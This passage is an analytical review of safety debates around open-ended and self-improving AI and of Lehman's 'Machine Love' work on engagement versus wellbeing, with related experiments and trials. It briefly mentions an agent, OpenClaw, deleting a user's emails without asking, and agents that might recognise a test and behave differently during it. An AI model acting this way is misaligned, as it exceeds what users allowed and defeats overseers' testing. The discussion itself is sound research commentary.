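Ecoffet and colleagues gave evidence for and against the idea that people can steer an open-ended process. Breeders turned wolves into dogs, and an experiment with foxes produced tame animals in only 30 generations. But when people released cane toads in Australia to control a pest, the toads did great ecological damage without affecting the pest. "Killer bees" came from an attempt to increase honey production.

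These cases differ in how much control people kept. The fox breeders decided which animals reproduced in every generation, and they selected for tameness, which they could observe directly. Nobody chose which cane toads bred after their release. This suggests that people can reshape what an open-ended process has produced if they keep control of selection and can see the trait they care about. Tameness would be harder to verify in an agent that could recognise a test and behave differently during it.

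The 2020 paper also proposed experiments, such as running a search for a while, copying its exact state several times, and letting each copy continue with a different random seed (the number that determines the program's chance events). If the copies end up in similar places, the outcome was largely settled when they split; otherwise, it depended on later chance events.

Researchers have since run versions of this test for other purposes. Ferguson and Lalejini (2026), in *Identifying potentiating events in evolutionary search using replay experiments*, evolved 1,000 populations of small programs to label a number as small, large or neither. Only three populations found a perfect solution. For each of these, they reran evolution 100 times from every generation before the solution. In one population, the chance of eventual success jumped from 1% to 40% within a single generation, while the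 best program's score stayed at 75%. The solution appeared 36 generations later. In another population, the chance rose from 5% to 62% as the best score went from 75% to 76%.

If the outcome had been a dangerous ability instead of a correct program, anyone watching the scores would have had little or no warning. This resembles, on a small scale, the sudden jump that worried Clune, although the search was directed at a fixed problem. The method can't be used as an alarm either. Ferguson and Lalejini point out that calculating the odds during a run would take longer than letting the run finish, and that replays are less useful for an outcome that no run has yet produced.

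In *Directing Open-Ended Evolution in Artificial Life via Multi-Scale Path Divergence*, Akhtyrchenko, Katsnelson and Ustyuzhanin (2026) saved 150 states from ten runs of Flow-Lenia, a simulated world in which lifelike patterns compete for a limited amount of material. They continued each state three times, changing only the random seed. In all ten runs, the three continuations diverged more from each other when they started from a state in which different parts of the world were behaving more differently. A run is therefore more sensitive to chance at some moments than at others, and researchers can partly identify the more sensitive moments from the state of the world. Neither this study nor Ferguson and Lalejini's used a search that produces agents capable of learning, so the experiment suggested in the 2020 paper is still only partly done.

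Another proposed test uses the MAP-Elites grid. The experimenter gives the search one list of cells to fill with good solutions and another in which it must never find one. Suppose each cell is a category of image, and the search has to produce a convincing dog without ever producing a convincing wolf. It can't generate convincing wolves to locate the boundary, because finding even one counts as failure, so it has to infer the boundary from related categories. If stepping stones are as unpredictable as Stanley and Lehman believe, the easiest route to the dog may lead through the wolf. Nobody seems to have published a run of this test, although it is closer than forking to what a safety engineer needs to know.

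### A difference of kind or of difficulty

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah welcomed the paper but doubted that its problems were new. In *Alignment Newsletter* #115, he wrote that making open-ended search safe would take much the same work as making safe a general AI built with deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error to earn a reward. He thought the same problems needed solving in both cases, though they differed in difficulty. He particularly liked the idea of studying how an environment shapes the agents that learn in it, because that would be useful for reinforcement learning too.

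Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) disagree in *Position*, saying that the challenges of open-ended AI "differ qualitatively" from those of systems that have a bounded task or don't change. They first released the paper as *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems*, and a revised version appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026.

Their argument starts from a definition with two parts. A system's products must be novel, which means that if an observer stops learning at some point, there will always be later products that this observer finds harder to predict. They must also be learnable, which means that an observer who has seen more of the system's history predicts later products better. Sheth and colleagues then call a product A acceptably safe at time t if

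Rₜ(A) = E[h(A) | Mₜ] ≤ ε

where h(A) is the harm it does, Mₜ is what the observer has learned by time t, and ε is the most expected harm that anyone is willing to accept. An early product can meet this condition while a later one fails it. A safety certificate for an open-ended system can therefore expire.

The definition doesn't fully support the conclusion. A system could produce unpredictable songs forever without harming anyone, and Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that novelty and learnability don't by themselves imply a failure of alignment. Learnability offers some reassurance, because an inspector who keeps studying the system will get better at predicting it. Those predictions may still not be good enough, but the argument is a reason to inspect repeatedly, as Sheth and colleagues recommend, rather than to give up on inspection.

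Their real-world examples fit Shah's view better than their own. In one, an agent called OpenClaw began deleting a user's emails after the software that condenses its memory discarded an instruction to ask first. The failure was serious, but it involved an assistant with a memory problem, not a search for novelty. They also argue that no open-ended system can maximize speed, novelty and safety at once. They cite OpenClaw's library of add-on skills, which grew to more than 5,400 while an audit found 512 vulnerabilities, but security often lags behind fast growth in ordinary software too.

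Shah's objection also holds against much of the 2020 paper. Proxies already fail in reinforcement learning, and its networks are already hard to understand. An open-ended search that invented new kinds of network would make interpretation harder, because many existing methods suit particular designs, but it would not create a new problem.

The argument that a safety certificate can expire holds up better, but it applies to any system that keeps learning after its safety test, whether or not the system searches for novelty. Such a system can develop behavior that the test didn't cover. An agent taken out of an open-ended search doesn't have this problem if people stop it from changing before they test it.

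The point about loyalty to the explicit incentives also withstands Shah's objection, and it comes closest to a difference in kind. A designer who uses reinforcement learning can keep correcting the reward until it describes the desired behaviour fairly well. When a search rewards only survival or novelty, making the agents more faithful to the reward brings them no closer to what the designer wants. Clune's concern about suffering also remains, since it isn't about control. Shah's objection is about which research is needed, and a developer has just as much reason to be cautious about a familiar problem that is much harder to solve as about a new one.

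### The case for building it anyway

In May 2026, the month Recursive launched publicly, Clune explained in *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks* why he is building such systems himself. He wrote that he takes the risks extremely seriously and has lost sleep over them. But he argues that superintelligence could cure all diseases, relieve poverty and stop the destruction of the environment, and he expects these benefits to outweigh the harm. He also thinks humanity will inevitably build self-improving AI, so people who care about safety should help build it. He adds that open-ended methods can themselves make AI safer.

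The inevitability argument has two weaknesses. In 2019, Clune supported it by saying that he struggled to think of a powerful technology that humanity had not invented soon after it was able to. Human cloning is a possible counterexample, since biologists have cloned monkeys but nobody has credibly reported cloning a person. Clune also made the argument conditional on AI-GAs being the fastest path to general AI, and human-designed systems have led so far. Even if powerful AI is inevitable, making it with AI-GAs, which Clune considered more dangerous than the manual path, may not be.

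A well-funded company may also bring self-improving AI closer and leave less time for safety research. Clune doesn't weigh this risk against the good that careful people can do by taking part. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a think tank concerned with extreme risks from technology, has called for pressure on AI companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately. That campaign is more likely to fail if the people best able to build the technology treat its arrival as inevitable.

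Clune's argument about safety tools has more evidence. One of his examples is Automated Capability Discovery, in which one language model, the "scientist", invents tasks to find out what another model, the "subject", can and can't do. *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) describes a loop like that of OMNI-EPIC. The scientist writes each task with a scoring method. If the task is new enough, the subject attempts it several times, and the result goes into the archive.

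With OpenAI's GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 tasks in 25 broad groups, at about ten cents each. GPT-4o solved a new logic puzzle with 17 clues but failed to carry out three arithmetic operations in a row. In a survey, people judged 92.2% of the tasks to be clear and valid. The automatic scores mostly agreed with human ones (an F1 score of 0.86, where 1 is perfect), but they were slightly too generous, and agreement dropped on the hardest tasks, where the abilities of a very powerful model would matter most. About a fifth of the proposals still counted as new at the end, so the search had not run out of new tasks to find.

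Repeated runs with different seeds also produced a consistent collection of tasks. This is some evidence that an open-ended search can be predictable, although the same language model guided every run and judged what was interesting. The method is a useful way to look for faults. But the model being tested doesn't change during the search, and the search produces test questions, so its success is a poor argument for building self-improving systems.

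Lehman and Stanley have a different reason for thinking that safety needs ideas from open-ended search. *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* (Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues, 2025), which Stanley co-wrote, argues that machine learning neglects Knightian uncertainty, which nobody can assign probabilities to because nobody has thought of the possibilities. Developers usually collect as many situations as they can anticipate, train one model on them and hope that it copes with the rest. If it doesn't, every copy may fail in the same way at once. Evolution instead keeps producing different ways of living, and unforeseen events eliminate those that can't cope. Lehman and colleagues want safety researchers to stop trying to anticipate everything and to build systems that recognise unfamiliar situations and adapt to them.

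One of their examples is the zebra mussel, which reached the Great Lakes from Europe in the ballast tanks of ships and thrived in conditions its ancestors had never met. It displaced native species and clogged water pipes. The robustness that helped the mussel is a large part of what makes an invasive species so hard to get rid of. An AI that could cope with anything might be just as hard to stop. Filtering out failures is also dangerous in the real world, where a failing system can hurt people before anyone removes it.

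Lehman, Stanley and their co-authors remark that AI researchers themselves face Knightian uncertainty about superintelligence and what it would be like. They do not estimate the danger. Their remark is in some tension with Clune's essay, which concludes that the benefits of superintelligence will outweigh its risks. If nobody can assign probabilities to what a superintelligence would do, Clune cannot have calculated this, and his conclusion is a personal judgement, as his own wording suggests.

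## Lehman's "Machine Love" and AI that serves human growth

Lehman's work on human wellbeing deals with much more ordinary systems than superintelligence, such as the programs that choose what people see on social media. In *Machine Love*, Lehman (2023) raises concerns about machine learning that exploits evolved drives, which the 2020 safety paper described as fallible proxies. Companies can now engineer products that attract people strongly without meeting the need behind the attraction. An endless feed of posts, for example, can soothe a lonely person for a while without giving them any company.

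He blamed this partly on revealed preference, an assumption machine learning shares with economics that people's choices show what they really want. Under this assumption, addiction is impossible, because anyone who keeps scrolling must prefer scrolling. A recommendation system that relies on revealed preference gives people more of what they chose before, including things they regret choosing. Many systems also maximise engagement, such as the time people spend on an app. This favours comfortable, familiar activities, which people can keep up for longer, over personal growth, which is often uncomfortable.

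### Maslow's gridworld

To demonstrate the problem, Lehman built a simulation based on the ideas of the psychologist Abraham Maslow. Maslow ranked human needs from physiological ones through safety, belonging and esteem to self-actualisation, which means realising one's potential. In the simulation, an agent moves around an 8-by-8 grid in which some cells meet one of its needs. Each of these cells has a salience (how attractive it is to the agent) and a replenishment rate (how well it meets the need).

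The agent follows fixed rules. It goes to the most salient cell it remembers for its lowest unmet need and stays there until that need is full or a lower one runs out. Each need has a level between 0 and 100 that drops by one point per step, while an ordinary cell adds seven.

These settings explain how an attractive but poor cell traps the agent. On an ordinary belonging cell, the need rises by a net six points per step, so it fills from empty in about 17 steps. A cell with a replenishment rate of 0.25 adds only 1.75 points per step, or 0.75 after the loss, so filling the need would take about 133 steps. But even a full physiological need runs out in 100 steps, so the agent has to leave to eat before the belonging need is full. It then returns to the same cell, which is still the most attractive, and rarely gets as far as esteem or self-actualisation.

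In the first experiment, Lehman compared a supportive grid, where more salient cells also met needs better, with an adversarial one. The adversarial grid had extra belonging cells that were highly salient but did little to replenish that need. Over 40 runs, agents in the adversarial grid had fewer needs met on average (p < 0.00001), and the number fell further as he lowered the replenishment rate.

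In the second experiment, an evolutionary algorithm redesigned the grid, starting from the supportive one. When Lehman rewarded it for the number of needs met, engagement rose as well, because the agent spent less time wandering. When he rewarded it for engagement, both rose at first. Then the algorithm produced grids with many attractive belonging cells that barely met the need, which held the agent longest, and the number of needs met fell. These grids also had plenty of cells for the lower needs, so the agent could eat quickly and return to the belonging cells.

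Lehman called these results intuitive given his assumptions, and he didn't claim that Maslow's hierarchy was the best theory of human needs. The simulation shows that engagement and wellbeing can diverge if people resemble the agent, but it doesn't show how often they do in real life. The second experiment is the more useful warning, because a company that checked both measures early on would see them rising together and might wrongly conclude that engagement was a safe target.

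### Love as a practical skill

Lehman thought that optimising for flourishing instead would cause new problems, because people disagree about what flourishing is and any fixed measure of it would leave something out. He turned to the psychoanalyst Erich Fromm, who described love as the skill of supporting someone else's growth, which people can learn. A machine could practise this skill without feeling anything. Lehman opposed machines that pretend to have emotions or take the place of friends. He wanted social media to help lonely people meet each other rather than offer them AI companions.

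Fromm divided the skill of loving into four parts. Care is active concern for a person's life and growth. Responsibility is being able and ready to respond. Many apps lack it because they give users no way to report that they regret the last hour they spent there. Respect is wanting people to grow in their own way and for their own sake. Knowledge is an understanding of the person that deepens over time.

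Lehman tested each part with davinci-003, a language model that OpenAI released in 2022. For care, he turned the agent's movements into a written log, in which an ordinary belonging cell became "met with friends" and a poor one became "browsed social media". A typical log from the adversarial grid alternated work and meals with 280-minute sessions of browsing. The model summarised each log and then judged, as a trusted friend might, whether the person was growing. It gave the right answer in all 15 runs on each grid. When Lehman optimised the grid's design for the model's approval, agents had an average of 3.60 needs met, compared with 2.38 when he optimised it for engagement.

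This system assesses people from their logs, but some people spend hours on social media and benefit from it. Lehman therefore added simulated users whose browsing met their need for belonging and then their higher needs, as it might for someone who had found a supportive community of artists. Their logs looked much like those of the addicted users, and the system wrongly classified them as not flourishing either.

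He then let the system ask users about their experience (responsibility) and gave their answers priority over its general assumptions about social media (respect). One user felt inadequate after seeing other people's perfect lives. Another had found interesting communities and was learning from them. With these answers, the system distinguished the harmed users from the helped ones in every run.

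A language model simulated the users, though, and Lehman's prompts told it that one kind of user was easily addicted and tended to feel inadequate, while the other easily found nourishing communities. The system only had to recover what the prompts had stated. Real users may not know that a habit is harming them, and Lehman himself argues that people often lack the self-knowledge to pursue what would fulfil them. If he is right, some addicted users will sincerely report that they are fine, and his experiment did not include such users.

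Knowledge is meant to help with what people can't see for themselves. Lehman had the model infer from simulated diaries about romantic relationships whether each partner was secure, anxious (afraid of being abandoned) or avoidant (uncomfortable with intimacy). It made no mistakes about secure couples or anxious-avoidant couples once it had four entries and answered only when at least 95% confident, but it usually misclassified an insecure person with a secure partner as secure. In a modified gridworld, an agent that received these inferences moved on to better partners sooner, but Lehman had programmed the simulation so that correct inferences made the agent more self-aware. He said studies with people were an important next step.

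### Evidence from real users

Nobody seems to have tested Lehman's system on people, but several trials are relevant to his claims. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran the one closest to the gridworld, described in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They adjusted a language model's internal activity to make five versions, from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

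In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the difference had shrunk to four points. Yet users of the warm versions felt sadder when conversations ended, and by the end of the month they wanted future AI companionship more than users of the cold versions did. Their emotional and social health was no better than that of people who used the cold versions.

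A product that people increasingly want without getting much from it resembles the attractive but poor cell in Lehman's gridworld. Across the whole trial, 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. The warm versions accounted for only part of this. Kirk and colleagues estimated one extra case for every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, or one in 11 when the conversations were also about personal matters. The trial didn't find that the warm versions made people's health worse, although the gridworld might suggest they would. But participants used the AI for only a few minutes a day, which left plenty of time for friends, while Lehman's agent spent most of its time in the poor cell.

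Good advice may not be enough to improve wellbeing either. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 people in Britain talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships, or, in a control group, about their hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 75% of those who had received advice said they had followed it, but their wellbeing was no higher than the control group's. People followed the advice slightly more often when the model had personal information about them (77.7% compared with 73.6%), and they reported higher wellbeing than those who got impersonal advice. This somewhat supports Fromm's emphasis on knowledge, but in Kirk and colleagues' trial, letting the model remember earlier conversations had no effect on people's health.

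The most encouraging result comes from Flourish, an app designed for wellbeing. Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, randomly assigned 486 American students to use the app or to wait for it. Its chatbot suggests activities such as paying someone a compliment or taking a walk in nature. Over six weeks, users' positive mood and sense of belonging rose slightly, and their loneliness fell more than the waiting group's. Depression and anxiety did not change significantly.

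The app's focus on life away from the screen is close to what Lehman recommends. But people who know they are getting help may report feeling better whatever the help is, and comparing them with people on a waiting list doesn't control for this. Two of the researchers work for the app's maker, and a third owns shares in the company. The app also rewards users with badges and streaks, which are common ways to increase engagement.

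### Judging a change in someone's preferences

In a January 2025 interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Daniel Filan pointed out that people also want to understand the world and have meaningful relationships, and asked why AI would erode these things. Lehman answered that people know what a meaningful life would look like, but give it up a little at a time for convenience. He said they need willpower to resist products companies have optimised to hold their attention. He worried that the market might reward AI companions that make users feel good without helping them connect with anyone else.

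Lehman also described a project to recommend books that could help a reader develop. It uses data from Goodreads, where people review books over many years and sometimes write that one changed their life. When he ranked books by the share of reviews that made this claim, self-help titles came first. Lehman suspected that some had given readers only the excitement of a new idea. A real change could also be a bad one. A system that looked for the easiest way to transform someone's worldview might recommend Ayn Rand to everybody, and he considered her philosophy a dead end.

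Filan suggested that, ideally, people could ask their future selves whether a change was good. Lehman replied that someone might approve of each step in a gradual change and still become a person they would never have wanted to be. He wanted to be an astronaut as a child, and that child might find his present life boring. He credited the researcher Micah Carroll with discussing the underlying question of whose preferences should be used to judge a person's future preferences. Letting the later self decide could justify almost any manipulation that leaves its victim content, while letting the earlier self decide would prevent people from ever outgrowing their present values.

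Lehman's provisional answer was to show readers how a book might affect them, or to let them name an aspiration, such as being able to appreciate *Ulysses* one day. This works for changes that people can foresee, but his own argument about stepping stones implies that they won't foresee some of the most valuable ones.

Lehman later joined a large group of researchers on a more systematic approach, *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan et al., 2025). They object that a list of preferences mixes values with addictions, fads and social pressure. They propose "thick models of value", which also represent the reasons behind a preference, such as wanting to be healthy in order to be there for one's children. An AI could then check whether a change in what someone wants came from rethinking what matters or from outside pressure. They count a change as legitimate if the person would endorse it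 after reflection. This rules out crude manipulation, but the person's earlier and later selves might still reach different conclusions after reflecting. They acknowledge that such models are still mostly theoretical.

### The charge of paternalism

Lehman took seriously the objection that a machine that promotes people's growth could easily end up deciding how they should live. He replied that the system should keep asking users whether it is having the effect they want, and that they should be able to opt out or, ideally, substitute another model. He wanted many competing versions to suit different cultures, with small trials first and no version becoming dominant. One system could also combine several conceptions of love, act where they agree and avoid anything deeply harmful by the standards of any one of them.

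Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), who include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, give a similar answer in *Positive Alignment*. They want AI to support flourishing as well as avoid harm. They think an AI may guide users towards their own higher goals if the users have authorised it, but not towards goals that somebody else sets for them. They also think people who just want an AI that follows instructions should be free to have one.

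These safeguards address the fear that a single system will impose one idea of the good life. They are less convincing as a remedy for compulsive use, because they bring back the problem of revealed preference. A person who can't stop scrolling may well opt out of the system that encourages them to stop. Kirk and colleagues' results suggest that the AI people use today affects which AI they will want tomorrow, so even a free choice between competing versions may partly reflect the influence of the last one. A user could make a binding choice in advance, as people do when they block a gambling site, but then the system would have to overrule what the user wants later, and respecting autonomy doesn't settle which wish should count.

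### More than one measure

Lehman connects this work to his earlier research through a distrust of single measures. "Machine Love" cites *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* to support the claim that optimizing a proxy too hard can undermine what it stands for. He makes the same connection in *We Need Positive Visions for AI Grounded in Wellbeing*, a 2024 essay in The Gradient that he wrote with Amanda Ngo, a coach who used to work at the AI company Elicit. His remedy has changed, however. He and Stanley removed the objective from the selection rule in their maze experiments, but for human wellbeing he keeps the objective and wants many imperfect measures of it.

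Lehman and Ngo argue that preventing harm isn't enough, because AI will change institutions such as schools regardless, and people need to decide what they want from those institutions. They propose working out what kind of future people want, measuring how AI affects wellbeing, training models to support it, and putting those models to use. They think this doesn't require an agreed theory of wellbeing, because people widely agree that things like close relationships and meaningful work make lives go better.

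They use autonomy as an example of how to measure wellbeing at several levels. Researchers could test whether a model can recognise what someone is trying to achieve, and whether it asks helpful questions instead of just giving answers. They could then study whether people use it to develop their own skills, and survey them about whether they feel more in control of their lives. If a model did well on the tests but its users felt less capable, researchers would see the problem in the survey results.

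Lehman and Ngo want public benchmarks because companies compete to do well on them, but this competition tends to turn benchmarks into direct targets for optimisation, which they say measures shouldn't be. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (2025) presents a benchmark of the kind they asked for. An answer earns three points for referring to principles of human flourishing but only a quarter of a point for being something the user can act on. A company could therefore raise its models' scores by training them to talk about flourishing, whether or not this helped anyone.

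Lehman's newer work is about the character of AI systems. In a statement published by HAI Lab (2025), a research group at Oxford, he wrote that he is developing a theory of "machine virtue". He argues that AI now acts as therapist, friend, teacher and reporter for huge numbers of people but lacks the virtues each role requires. A good therapist, for instance, helps patients manage without therapy, but a company that earns money from continued use has little reason to want that.
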